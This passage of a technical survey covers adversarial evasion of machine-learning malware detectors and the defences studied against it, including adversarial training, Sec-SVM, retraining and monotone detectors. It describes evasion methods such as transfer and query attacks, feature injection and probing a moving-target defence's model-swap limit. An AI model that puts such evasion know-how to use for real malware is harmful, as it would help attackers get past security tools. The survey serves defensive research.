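For comparison, they included two voting systems and a neural network trained on altered malware. They also added a third dataset, AndroZoo, with more recent Android apps.

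In the transfer attack, the attacker submits up to about 1,500 samples, records the verdicts and trains four substitute models of different types. The attacker then sends only altered malware that fools at least three of the four. In the query attack, the attacker changes one feature of the malware at a time to match a benign sample, and checks the verdict after each change. A better-informed attacker first adds the features most common in benign software.

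| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, highest success against any defence | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Query, random order, average of all defences | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Query, most common first, average of all defences | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |

The attacker could only add features on SLEIPNIR, so that column measures pure feature injection. The random query attack resembles Herzog's informed random attacker more than the blind one, because it works on feature vectors and changes only features the detector reads. Most defences failed within 150 queries on SLEIPNIR and within 100 on the other two datasets.

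StratDef was one of the hardest defences to evade. On AndroZoo, the transfer attack succeeded against it less than 1% of the time, but the random query attack succeeded much more often. On DREBIN, the query attack succeeded about 20% of the time.

Some of the other defences hardly varied the models they used. MTDeep's calculation always chose a single model, and DeepMTD didn't seem to be replacing its variants effectively. Rashid and Such resubmitted each successful sample 100 times, and it passed every time against every defence except StratDef. In the transfer attack, repeat submissions to StratDef passed 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. StratDef's random choice therefore made successful samples considerably less reliable on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR but made little difference on DREBIN.

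Morphence replaces its models after a certain number of queries, and its protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing that number. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same sample 10,000 times. The verdict changed between 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000, so they inferred that the limit was about 1,000 or less. An attacker who knows the limit could finish an attack before the models change.

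### When the attacker doesn't know about a feature

Game theory gives a more precise account of when randomness and secrecy help. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an attacker who chooses a feature vector v, gains a reward R(v) and loses c_d if detected. The defender gains from detecting attacks but loses from false alarms. Dritsoula et al. look for an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

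They found that the defender has to randomise among simple detectors, each of which flags everything above some level of reward to the attacker. Suppose an attacker can send 1, 2 or 3 units of traffic, worth 1, 2 and 3, and detection costs 4. If the defender always flags 3 units and nothing else, the attacker sends 2 and is never caught. At equilibrium, each step up in reward raises the chance of detection by

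(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d = ¼.

The detection rates are then 0%, 25% and 50%, and the attacker's expected gain is 1 whether it sends 1, 2 or 3 units. Suppose that 70%, 20% and 10% of normal users send 1, 2 and 3 units, that one sender in five is an attacker, and that the defender loses 2 for each false alarm. The attacker then chooses the three levels 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The defender catches 20% of attacks and falsely flags 10% of normal users.

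Dritsoula and colleagues also use their model to decide whether a defender should buy a new sensor that supplies another feature. The sensor's value can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows that the defender reads that feature. In the same example, suppose a second feature occurs in every attack and in 10% of normal traffic, regardless of volume. While the attacker doesn't know that the defender reads it, the defender can flag everything that contains it and catch every attack, with the same 10% false alarm rate.

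Now suppose the attacker learns about the second feature and can drop it without making the attack less rewarding. By the theorem, the defender needs only detectors based on the attacker's reward, which the second feature doesn't affect. The equilibrium is therefore the same as without the feature, and the detection rate falls back to 20%. The feature keeps some of its value only if avoiding it makes the attack less rewarding.

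How well a hidden feature withstands feature injection also depends on whether it indicates benign software or malware. If the feature is common in benign programs and rare in malware, an attacker who learns of it can add it. If it is something the malware needs, the attacker can't remove it and has to outweigh it with other additions. In either case, an attacker whose samples suddenly all fail has good reason to suspect a new feature and look for it.

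## Training on samples with injected features

A defender who can't keep the features secret can try to train the detector to ignore what attackers add. Adversarial training does this by putting altered malware into the training data with the correct label. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered after training on messages containing the good words. However, the next attack may not resemble the ones in the training data.

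### The training loop

Adversarial training has four steps:

1. Train a detector on labelled samples.
2. Attack it by searching for the additions to each malicious training sample that lower its score the most.
3. Label the altered samples as malware. This is correct, because they still contain everything they did before.
4. Retrain on the original and altered samples together, then go back to step 2.

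Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, express the goal as finding the model that minimises the average of

L(x, y) + max L(x′, y).

Here L is the loss, which grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label y. The maximum is over every altered version x′ of the sample x that the attacker could make. Nobody can check all of them, so the search in step 2 approximates the maximum.

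In the toy linear detector from earlier, the map library's weight of −0.9 lets the altered malware pass with a score of 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. Training on the altered app might change that weight to −0.3. The altered app then scores 1.5 and no longer passes, while the benign app scores 0.3 and still passes. But if a calendar view also has a weight of −0.9 and the search never tried it, the attacker can add that instead.

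PDFRate's designers trained the detector on one kind of alteration, and it failed against another. Dillon's retrained network did better, but he tested it only on the kind of mixture he had trained it on.

### Attacks that the training left out

Li and colleagues measured the problem on 5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign Android apps, using the 10,000 most common DREBIN features. They trained one small neural network normally and another on altered samples from a single search method, which adjusts many features slightly and then rounds the result to zeros and ones. They also built a group of five networks that trained on altered samples and learned to reconstruct a sample from a corrupted copy. They ran nine white-box attacks on 800 malicious test apps. The table shows how much of the altered malware each defence detected under four of these attacks.

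| Attack | Normal network | Trained on altered samples | Group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| the search method used in training | 1.1% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| adds many features at each step | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| adds the best single feature at each step | 0% | 61.1% | 91.8% |
| imitates a benign app, best of ten | 11.6% | 68.3% | 79.8% |

The single retrained network missed almost 40% of the malware when the attacker added one well-chosen feature at a time. Li and colleagues think the search used in training rarely produced samples with so few changes. The group of five networks did much better against this attack, though slightly worse against the attack used in training.

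Both defences raised the false-positive rate, from 0.32% for the normal network to 1.78% for the retrained one and 2.46% for the group. Li and colleagues call this a small side effect, but a more than fivefold increase would be a serious problem for anyone scanning large numbers of benign apps.

The attacks changed feature vectors, and some could remove features as well as add them. Li and colleagues altered ten real apps to see whether they would still work after such changes. Eight of the originals ran on an emulator, but only five of the altered versions did, so the simulated attacks were probably somewhat stronger than real attacks.

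Li and colleagues also built a defence without knowing anything about the attack, for a contest that MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised with a 2019 workshop on AI for cyber security (AICS). Entrants received 12,536 labelled samples of Windows malware and had to sort another 3,133 into five types, including worms and adware. The organisers had altered some of the test samples but didn't say which or how. The features recorded sequences of one to three system calls, with numbers replacing the calls' names, so entrants couldn't tell which changes would leave a program working.

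The team trained ten networks, each on a random half of the features, and averaged their outputs. They converted the counts to zeros and ones, which limits the effect of repeating a call. Since they had no known attack to train on, they made small changes to the feature vectors in whatever direction most increased the loss, whether or not a real program could change that way.

Their entry won the contest. Its F1, averaged over the five types, was 88.3% on unaltered samples and 63.0% on altered ones, for a combined score of 73.6%. A later version with five networks classified 76% of the altered samples correctly. On the Android data, the group of five had detected an average of 89% under white-box attack, and Li and colleagues think the difference shows how much it helps to know about the attack.

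That comparison is weak, because sorting malware into five types is a different task from separating it from benign software. Their Android results provide a fairer comparison. The network that trained with knowledge of the changes an attacker could make detected 81% of malware on average across the nine white-box attacks. A similar network that trained only on small changes, as in the contest, detected 58%.

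### Sec-SVM limits every weight

Demontis and colleagues designed Sec-SVM to make evasion harder without training on altered samples. They started from the observation that an attacker who changes K features can lower a linear score by at most the sum of the K largest weights, ignoring their signs. The average drop per change therefore satisfies

(f(x) − f(x′))/K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|)/K ≤ |w₍₁₎|,

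where |w₍₁₎| is the largest weight, |w₍₂₎| the next largest, and so on. Reducing the largest weights forces the attacker to make more changes.

DREBIN's ordinary support vector machine chooses the weights that minimise

½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a benign one, and the threshold is zero. The first sum keeps the weights small. The other penalises each training app that is on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the two. Sec-SVM minimises the same expression but also requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper limit. Demontis and colleagues chose these limits by simulating white-box attacks on apps held back from training, so altered samples still influenced the detector indirectly.

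At a 1% false positive rate, a white-box attacker could cut DREBIN's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though these figures give 7.5. Sec-SVM detected only slightly less unaltered malware than DREBIN, and its largest weight was about 0.5, compared with 2.5 in DREBIN. Sec-SVM limited the weights of benign features more tightly than those of malicious ones, so the attacker mostly removed features instead of adding them. An attacker who could only add features would presumably have needed more changes.

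Newer tests allow far more changes than that. In the benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, a white-box attacker who could add up to 100 code fragments evaded both Sec-SVM and DREBIN every time. Sec-SVM also had a lower F1 on unaltered apps, at 26.9% compared with DREBIN's 30.5%.

### When altered malware matches benign software

Demontis and colleagues also found that when their simulated attacker changed many features to imitate benign apps, the malicious and benign vectors became too similar for any learning method to separate reliably.

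Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) used this problem in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* to explain when retraining can help. In the toy example, the malware with the map library has the vector (1,1,1). If no training app had that vector, the detector had no evidence about it, and retraining can teach it that the combination means malware. They call this blind-spot evasion. But if many benign messaging apps also send texts, read the subscriber's number and show maps, they have the same vector, so a detector that flags the altered malware has to flag them too. Maiorca and colleagues call this mimicry evasion, and the defender can stop it only by adding features that distinguish the two groups.

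They divide the extra error that an attack causes into two parts:

E_a(f\*) − E(f\*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f\*)] + [E_a(f\*) − E_a(f′)].

E is the error rate on ordinary data, and E_a is the error rate when the attacker alters the malware. The best possible detector is f\* for ordinary data and f′ for altered data. Suppose f\* has an E of 2% and an E_a of 40%, while f′ has an E_a of 30%. The attack then adds 38 percentage points of error to f\*. Retraining can remove at most 10 of these, and the other 28 are due to the features.

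To test this, they built FlashBuster, a malware detector for files that run in Adobe's Flash player. It counted features such as frames, sounds and calls to built-in functions. They kept the 50 counts that best separated malicious files from benign ones and capped each at 10. The data included 2,209 malicious and 4,426 benign files, and half of them were used for training. The attacker could only increase the counts.

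After 100 additions, all the altered malware evaded the support vector machines, even with a threshold that allowed 5% false positives. A random forest still detected 40%, but the attacker had prepared the samples using a substitute model instead of the forest itself. Maiorca and colleagues then added 3,000 altered samples to the training data and attacked again, but retraining made little difference.

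To find out why, they estimated how much the altered malware overlapped with benign files, and used this to estimate an upper limit on the error of the best possible detector. Making 100 additions raised this limit by 0.076 when the attack targeted the original detector and by 0.131 when it targeted the retrained one. Retraining seems to have closed some blind spots, which led the attack to make the malware look more like benign files. Maiorca and colleagues concluded that none of their features was much more common in malware than in benign files, so an attacker could imitate benign files just by adding content.

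The estimate is rough because it assumes both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The experiment also covered only one round of retraining, so it doesn't rule out that more rounds would have helped. Retraining worked much better in the PDF experiments of Tong and colleagues, where the malware had a few features it couldn't work without.

Retraining helped FlashBuster detect ordinary new malware. Maiorca and colleagues trained it on malware from before 2016 and tested it on 787 malicious files from 2016. Adding altered samples to the training data raised the detection rate from 69.5% to 85.1% for one support vector machine and from 65.7% to 75.0% for the random forest. The test contained no benign files, though, so part of the gain could come from flagging more files of every kind.

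In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024) wanted to reduce DREBIN's reliance on spurious correlations, where a feature is associated with one label in the training data for reasons unrelated to what the malware does. For example, permission to use the internet had a negative weight in DREBIN. When they added this permission to test malware that lacked it, DREBIN's detection rate fell from 96.4% to 86.3%.

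Their method groups features that tend to occur together and gives the detector only one new feature per group. This feature is 1 if the weights of the group's members present in the app add up to more than a threshold. With member weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1, for example, the attacker has to add two members to set the feature to 1. Adding the internet permission alone had no effect on the new detector.

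Bostani and colleagues trained the detectors on 50,000 apps and attacked each detector directly, using 500 malicious apps. The white-box attack transplanted code from benign apps. The other attack, EvadeDroid, could make up to ten queries.

| Detector | Unaltered malware detected | Detected under white-box attack | Features added by white-box attacker | Detected under EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
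| DREBIN | 87.2% | 0% | 9.2 | 26.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0% | 6.6% | 37.9 | 31.9% |
| Grouped features | 77.5% | 13.8% | 86.1 | 87.0% |

Grouping made white-box evasion take more work, but the attacker still succeeded 86% of the time. The white-box attacker chose code by how well it overlapped with a group, so a more precise search might have done better. The 87% against EvadeDroid is more impressive, but EvadeDroid was allowed only ten queries. In the benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, where EvadeDroid could add up to 100 fragments, it evaded DeepDrebin 99.4% of the time. Grouping also lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware by about ten percentage points.

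Sec-SVM's measured detection rate depends heavily on which detector the test attack targets. It detected 97.6% of the apps that the white-box attacker had prepared against DREBIN, compared with 6.6% of those prepared against Sec-SVM itself.

### Detecting the alteration

A defender can also leave the malware detector unchanged and train a separate detector to recognise altered samples. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, designed HagDe, a filter that does this for Android apps. It relies on attackers stopping as soon as the verdict changes, which leaves the altered app just below the threshold. In the toy example, the altered malware scores 0.9 and the benign app −0.3, so raising both scores by 0.2 changes the verdict only for the altered app.

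HagDe works in three stages:

1. It trains a neural network to imitate the malware detector's verdicts, because detectors such as random forests don't have the gradients that the next stage needs.
2. It changes each app's feature vector in 15 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss for the app's original verdict, and records the loss after every step. The loss should rise faster for an altered app.
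3. A random forest learns to tell altered apps from normal ones by these sequences of losses.

The changed vectors in the second stage don't have to correspond to working apps, since HagDe uses them only for measurement.

Zhang and colleagues tested HagDe on 15 combinations of attack and detector. Its average F1 was 92.9%, compared with 84.2% for the best of three methods originally developed for images. But half the test apps were altered, and HagDe wrongly flagged about 7% of the normal apps. If one app in a hundred were altered, fewer than one alarm in eight would be correct.

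The random forest also trained on samples from the same attack it was tested on, so these results don't show how well HagDe would do against a new attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could keep adding features after the verdict changed to benign. Pierazzi and colleagues had already shown that white-box attackers could lower malware's score to one typical of benign apps, and HagDe's main clue should largely disappear at that score.

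### Retraining every month

Operators have to update their detectors as malware changes, so they could include altered samples in each update. Li, Akil and Bertino tried this with the Windows image detector described earlier. Each month, the detector combines a few newly labelled programs with a larger collection of older ones and learns to represent both similarly. Training on altered images reduced the white-box attack's success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%, and training on altered programs reduced that of the attack on real programs from 13% to 5.1%. Neither defence worked against the attack that the other was designed for.

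The best training data also depended on the attack. For the white-box attack, altering only the new samples left a success rate of 28.6%, while altering the old ones too reduced it to 3.2%. For the attack on real programs, altering the old samples too reduced the success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%. It also lowered malware detection by 32% to 44% and required about 77 times the resources for training.

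Herzog and colleagues tested monthly retraining against pure feature injection. Starting in January 2022, a white-box attacker added code fragments to every malicious app until the detector classified it as benign. Each month, analysts labelled 400 apps, normally those with the least certain classifications. Any altered malware among them went into the training data with the correct label. The table covers July 2022 to December 2024 and compares these results with those for attacks that never entered the training data.

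| Detector | Attack success, no attacked samples in training | Attack success, attacked samples in training | F1 without attack | F1 under attack, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 100% | 100% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 100% | 85.8% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% | 38.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5% | 17.4% |
| RAMDA | 64.4% | 36.2% | 36.3% | 25.2% |
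| DRMD | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 32.3% |

The two attack success rates aren't exactly comparable, because the earlier one is an average of monthly rates and the later one pools all the months. But the differences between detectors are large. Retraining cut the attack success rate against DRMD by about three quarters, although DRMD's F1 still fell by 11 points. Retraining didn't help DREBIN, which detected almost no altered malware.

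This may be because DREBIN uses a weighted sum, so a feature's effect can't depend on what else the app contains, as it can in a neural network such as DRMD. Adding features would become useless to an attacker only if DREBIN had no negative weights, like monotone detectors, and 400 labels a month may not be enough to eliminate them.

Herzog and colleagues also tested an attacker who keeps adding fragments until the detector classifies the app as benign with enough confidence that analysts are unlikely to label it. This should keep altered malware out of the training data. The strategy raised the attacker's success rate against HCC from 82.9% to 90.9% but lowered it against DRMD from 26.0% to 20.7%.

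In both versions, the attacker used the same method and the same collection of fragments throughout. DRMD may therefore have learned to recognise those fragments, and an attacker with new benign code might do better than 26%.

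## Detectors whose score cannot fall when features are added

Monthly retraining didn't help DREBIN, probably because the retrained model still had some negative weights, which let an attacker lower its score by adding features. An attacker has nothing useful to add against a monotone detector, because adding features can never lower its score.

### The guarantee and its price

For two feature vectors, write x ≤ x′ if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, so that x′ contains everything in x and possibly more. A detector with score f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). The proof that feature injection cannot turn a malicious verdict benign takes two lines:

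1. Adding features only changes zeros to ones, so the altered sample x′ satisfies x ≤ x′.
2. Therefore f(x′) ≥ f(x) > t, and the detector still calls the sample malicious.

The proof holds however many features the attacker adds and however much the attacker knows, so a white-box attacker does no better than one who knows nothing about the detector. The proof covers only malware that the detector caught before any features were added.

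A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights. The toy detector has weights of 1.2 for sending texts (T), 0.6 for reading the subscriber's number (S) and −0.9 for a map library (M), so setting the last weight to 0 makes it monotone. The malicious app, with T and S, then scores 1.8 with or without the map library, and the benign app, with S and M, scores 0.6. With the threshold at 1, the detector still classifies both correctly. But a legitimate messaging app with all three features, which used to score 0.9 and pass, now scores 1.8 and is flagged. Any monotone detector that flags the malware must also flag the messaging app, because the messaging app has all the malware's features and so must score at least as high.

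Fleshman, Raff and colleagues trained such detectors in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Benign features end up with a weight of zero, though they still help to set the threshold during training. One of their detectors recorded which six-byte sequences a Windows program contained. Appending the 41 sequences most indicative of benign files got every malicious file past the ordinary version and none past the monotone one. The constraint lowered recall from 98.7% to 88.5%.

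They also built monotone spam filters, an alternative to the constant retraining that Lowd and Meek had recommended. On messages from 2006, seven added words defeated an ordinary filter every time and had no effect on the monotone one. But the monotone filter was less accurate on unaltered mail, at 82.6% compared with 96.5% for the ordinary filter. On messages from 2007, the figures were 93.6% and 99.7%.

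### Why the last layer is not enough

A neural network adds up its inputs several times, and a negative weight in any of these sums can let an added feature lower the score. In the earlier toy network, the calendar view (C) has a weight of −0.8 in the first hidden unit, so that

h₁ = max(0, T + S − 1 − 0.8C).

The second unit, h₂, responds to harmless features. The score is 2h₁ − h₂, and the threshold is 1. The table shows what happens to an app with T and S if the designer removes the negative weights from one layer or both.

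| Layers without negative weights | Score before additions | Harmless features added | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| last only (score = 2h₁) | 2 | calendar view | 0.4 |
| first only (score = 2h₁ − h₂) | 2 | map library and one other | 0.5 |
| both | 2 | any | 2 |

In the first row, the calendar view lowers h₁ from 1 to 0.2 before the last layer receives it. In the second, nothing can lower h₁, but the two additions raise h₂ to 1.5 and the last layer subtracts it. With both layers constrained, no sum can fall when its inputs rise, and neither can max(0, ·), so the final score can't fall either. The constant −1 in h₁ can stay negative because it is the same for every app. (Two negative weights in succession can also cancel out, so the rule is stricter than it has to be, but it is easy to enforce.)

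Herzog and colleagues confirmed this on DeepDrebin. When only the output layer was constrained, the white-box attacker still succeeded every time, and F1 on unaltered apps fell from 37.5% to 17.5%. When every layer was constrained, no attack succeeded, but F1 fell to 13.1%. *Mal2GCN* (2021) describes a detector that analyses a Windows program's functions and the calls between them. It also reports that constraining only one of the detector's two parts was not enough.

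An earlier experiment found a much smaller loss of accuracy. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) describes evasion as exploiting rules of the form "A and B and not C means malware", where the attacker adds C. Forbidding negative weights stops a network from learning such rules. On the original DREBIN apps, the constrained and unconstrained networks both missed 6.29% of malware, but the constraint raised the false positive rate from 0.21% to 0.75%. The attack succeeded 96.7% of the time against the unconstrained network and never succeeded against the constrained one.

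Vocabulary size explains little of the gap between these two results, because increasing the constrained DeepDrebin's vocabulary from 10,000 to 100,000 strings raised its F1 only to 16.7%. Herzog and colleagues tested on apps newer than most of the training data, which probably matters more.

Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them. The resulting network was less accurate than the fully constrained one and could still be evaded. One possible reason is that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one, so a weight that adds little to the penalty can still have a large effect on the score.

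### When adding to a file lowers a feature

The proof assumes that adding content to a file never lowers any of the detector's inputs. Fleshman and colleagues found an exception in MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. MalConv needs inputs of a fixed length, so it pads the end of shorter files. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, and the network learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware. An attacker who appended content replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence.

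The attack got 95.4% of files past the ordinary network but only 0.6% past the constrained one, and the files that passed the constrained one were all small. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues proposed making the padding contribute nothing to the score, but *Mal2GCN* traces the weakness to a more basic part of MalConv's design, the initial conversion of each byte into a list of eight numbers. Replacing one byte with another can lower some of those numbers whatever the later weights are. Other researchers have since evaded the constrained network by appending content.

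*Mal2GCN* has a similar problem because it averages its results over all the functions in a program. Its guarantee covers code added inside existing functions, but an attacker who adds whole functions may be outside it, since the added functions can lower the average. For example, if three functions have values of 6, 0 and 0, their average is 2, and adding three more with values of 0 lowers it to 1.

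### Choosing features that attackers can only add

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, first asked which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They reviewed 13 categories of features that earlier researchers had used for Windows programs, some recorded by running the program in an isolated environment. They kept all or part of eight categories, or about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

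| Features | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| imported functions | kept | easy to add, hard to remove if the malware uses them |
| file, process and registry operations | kept | the same |
| signature of a trusted company | kept in reverse | easy to remove, hard to obtain |
| use of a packer, which hides a program's contents | kept as one feature | malware that uses a packer has a reason to |
| network addresses contacted | dropped | easy to change |
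| names that malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice | dropped | easy to change |
| metadata in the file's header | dropped | easy to change |
| sequences of Windows calls | dropped | an extra call can break up a sequence |

Incer and colleagues first had to rewrite some features. An attacker can easily switch from one packer to another, which would set one feature to 0 and another to 1, so they replaced the separate packer features with a single one for any packer. They also turned counts into thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files", because extra operations can change such a feature from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0.

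A monotone detector can use some benign evidence, such as a trusted company's signature. The signature feature is 1 if the signature is missing, so having the signature lowers the score. This is safe as long as attackers can't get their malware signed. The list of trusted companies included only those that signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and the researchers checked it by hand.

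The detector adds up the outputs of 1,000 small decision trees. Wherever a tree tests a feature, the training software requires the branch for programs with the feature to give at least as high a value as the branch for programs without it, and applies the same limits to every later test on those branches. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 antivirus scans from before that date and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector that used all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%.

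They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It ranged from 8 to 20 points across the five dates. The monotone detector also had only half the features, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having fewer features from the effect of monotonicity. No one attacked the detector in the study, so the claim that it is secure depends on whether the analysis of the features is right.

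Flagging a program when either detector flags it can recover much of the lost detection. The table gives the results for one of the five dates, at false-positive rates of about 1%.

| Detector | Malware caught without an attack | Malware still caught whatever the attacker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | no guarantee |
| Monotone | 62% | 62% |
| Both together | 73% | 56% |

The last figure is lower than 62% because the two detectors share a single false-positive limit, so the monotone one needs a stricter threshold. That seems a good tradeoff if most malware authors don't attack the detector.

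In late 2018, Microsoft added monotone linear models to the cloud protection service of its commercial product Defender ATP. It reports that these models detect less malware overall than its ordinary models but catch attacks that would otherwise have gone undetected because of clean features.

### Is monotonicity the only way?

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved a general connection between monotonicity and robustness. Let M be the set of changes an attacker can make, and write P ≤_M P′ if those changes can turn program P into P′. Let φ(P) be the program's feature vector and τ the threshold. A detector f is robust if, whenever P ≤_M P′,

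f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Their first result is that a detector is robust if f is monotone and none of the changes in M lowers any feature. MalConv's padding violates the second condition.

Conversely, the second result shows that every robust detector f is equivalent to a monotone detector on features computed from the original ones. The proof sorts all feature vectors by their scores. A function g maps each vector to numbers that rise in that order, and a function h maps those numbers back to a vector with the same score. Then f(h(g(v))) = f(v), and f(h(·)) is monotone. In the simplest case, g outputs the score itself. The theorem therefore shows that suitable features exist, but not how to find them.

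The published proof has a small gap. It assumes that the attacker's changes never lower the score, but the definition of robustness concerns only the verdict. If the threshold is 1 and a malware sample's score falls from 3 to 2, the sample is still detected, so the detector can meet the definition while violating the assumption. Using the verdict (0 or 1) in place of the score closes the gap, because robustness means that the attacker's changes never lower the verdict.

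Suppose an attacker can add any feature to any sample. A detector that nobody can evade this way must have a verdict that is monotone in the original features, whatever its internal design. Otherwise, some addition would turn a malicious verdict benign, and the attacker could make it. The detector can safely use benign evidence only if attackers can't add that evidence, as with a trusted signature.

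### Learning which changes attackers can make

Gimenez and colleagues used their theorem to design a detector called ERDALT, which learns suitable features from examples of attacks. For each altered program, they subtract the original feature vector from the new one. If an attacker replaces one function for opening files with an equivalent one, the count for the first falls by 1 and the count for the second rises by 1, so the difference is (−1, +1). This change could evade a monotone detector that used the two counts separately, but it would not affect the score of one that used only their total.

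ERDALT learns such combinations in its first layer, which is a purely linear layer L. Training pushes L(δ) to be zero or more for every difference δ in the examples. The layers above it are monotone. If an attacker makes several changes with differences δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the first layer's output changes by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …. When every term is zero or more, the sum is too, so the final score can't fall.

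This proof requires the set of possible differences to be finite and fully known during training. Real attacks often won't meet that condition, because the same added code can have different side effects in different programs, and attackers can invent changes that no one has recorded. The paper introducing ERDALT describes it as only empirically robust.

They trained it on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs, with 1,033 altered programs as examples of attacks. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, with a limit of one minute per attack. The attacks altered real files without changing what the programs did. The table shows how much each part of the design contributes. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and the last column gives the share of the 200 programs that the detector still caught after every attack.

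| Linear layer | Monotone layers | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| yes | no | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| no | yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| yes | yes (ERDALT) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The third row shows that adding a monotone constraint to an existing detector can make it worse. The constrained network was easier to evade than the ordinary one, and less accurate. Both networks read a standard set of features called EMBER, which includes proportions, such as how often each byte value occurs. If a suspicious byte makes up 30% of a file, doubling the file's length with other bytes reduces its share to 15%.

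Two alternatives to ERDALT performed well. Random forests trained on the same altered programs reached an AUC of 97.6%, and about 95% of attacks on adversarially trained models failed. Another simple method was to drop every feature that any recorded attack had lowered. An ordinary random forest using the remaining features had an AUC of 95.2% and resisted all the attacks on the 200 programs. But unlike a monotone detector, it has no protection against an attacker who finds a benign feature to add, and the test used only eight attacks, for a minute each.

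### How MalSets works

The constrained version of DeepDrebin lost almost two thirds of its F1. Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to avoid most of this loss by constraining only the last step. It processes an app in five steps:

1. It extracts the app's feature strings, as DREBIN does, but keeps all of them instead of only those in a fixed vocabulary.
2. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers (an embedding). The encoder stays fixed, and strings with similar text tend to get similar numbers.
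3. A small neural network reduces each list to 200 numbers, called channels, none of them negative. It processes every string separately.
4. For each channel, MalSets keeps the largest value that any string in the app produced (max pooling).
5. It multiplies the 200 maxima by weights that cannot be negative, adds them up with a constant and compares the result with a threshold.

The weights in step 3 can be positive or negative. This is safe because a string's channel values depend only on that string, so nothing the attacker adds can change the values of the strings already there. If r(S) is the list of maxima for an app with strings S, and the attacker adds strings o, then each entry of the new list is

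max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S).

The maxima can only rise, and the last step can't turn a rise into a lower score.

An example with three features and two channels shows why steps 4 and 5 both matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the small network gives T the values (0.9, 0.1), S the values (0.3, 0.6) and M the values (0.2, 0.8). MalSets would use non-negative weights, here 2 and 1, with a threshold of 2. An unconstrained version might have learned weights of 2 and −1 with a threshold of 1.1, because benign apps tend to have high values in the second channel.

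| App | Largest values | Score with weights 2 and 1 | Score with weights 2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| malicious (T, S) | (0.9, 0.6) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| the same with M added | (0.9, 0.8) | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| benign (S, M) | (0.3, 0.8) | 1.4 | −0.2 |

Both versions classify the unaltered apps correctly. Adding the map library raises the constrained version's score from 2.4 to 2.6 but lowers the unconstrained version's score below its threshold. The unconstrained version fails only because its last step subtracts the second channel.

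Summing the channel values instead of taking their maximum would also give a monotone detector, because the values are never negative. But a large benign app might then get a high score from the combined weak signals of hundreds of ordinary strings. In the experiments, using the sum reduced F1 from 38.4% to 36.3%.

### What MalSets gains and loses

Herzog and colleagues compared four monotone detectors with their unconstrained counterparts. None of the five attackers, which ranged from blind to white-box, evaded a monotone detector.

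| Type of detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

The experiment simulated only additions, so the absence of evasions adds little to the proof. The F1 scores on unaltered apps are more informative. MalSets scored 38.4%, slightly better than the ordinary DeepDrebin's 37.5%. But an F1 of 38.4% means that at least one of precision and recall was no higher than 38.4%, so operators would still miss many malicious apps, face many false alarms, or both.

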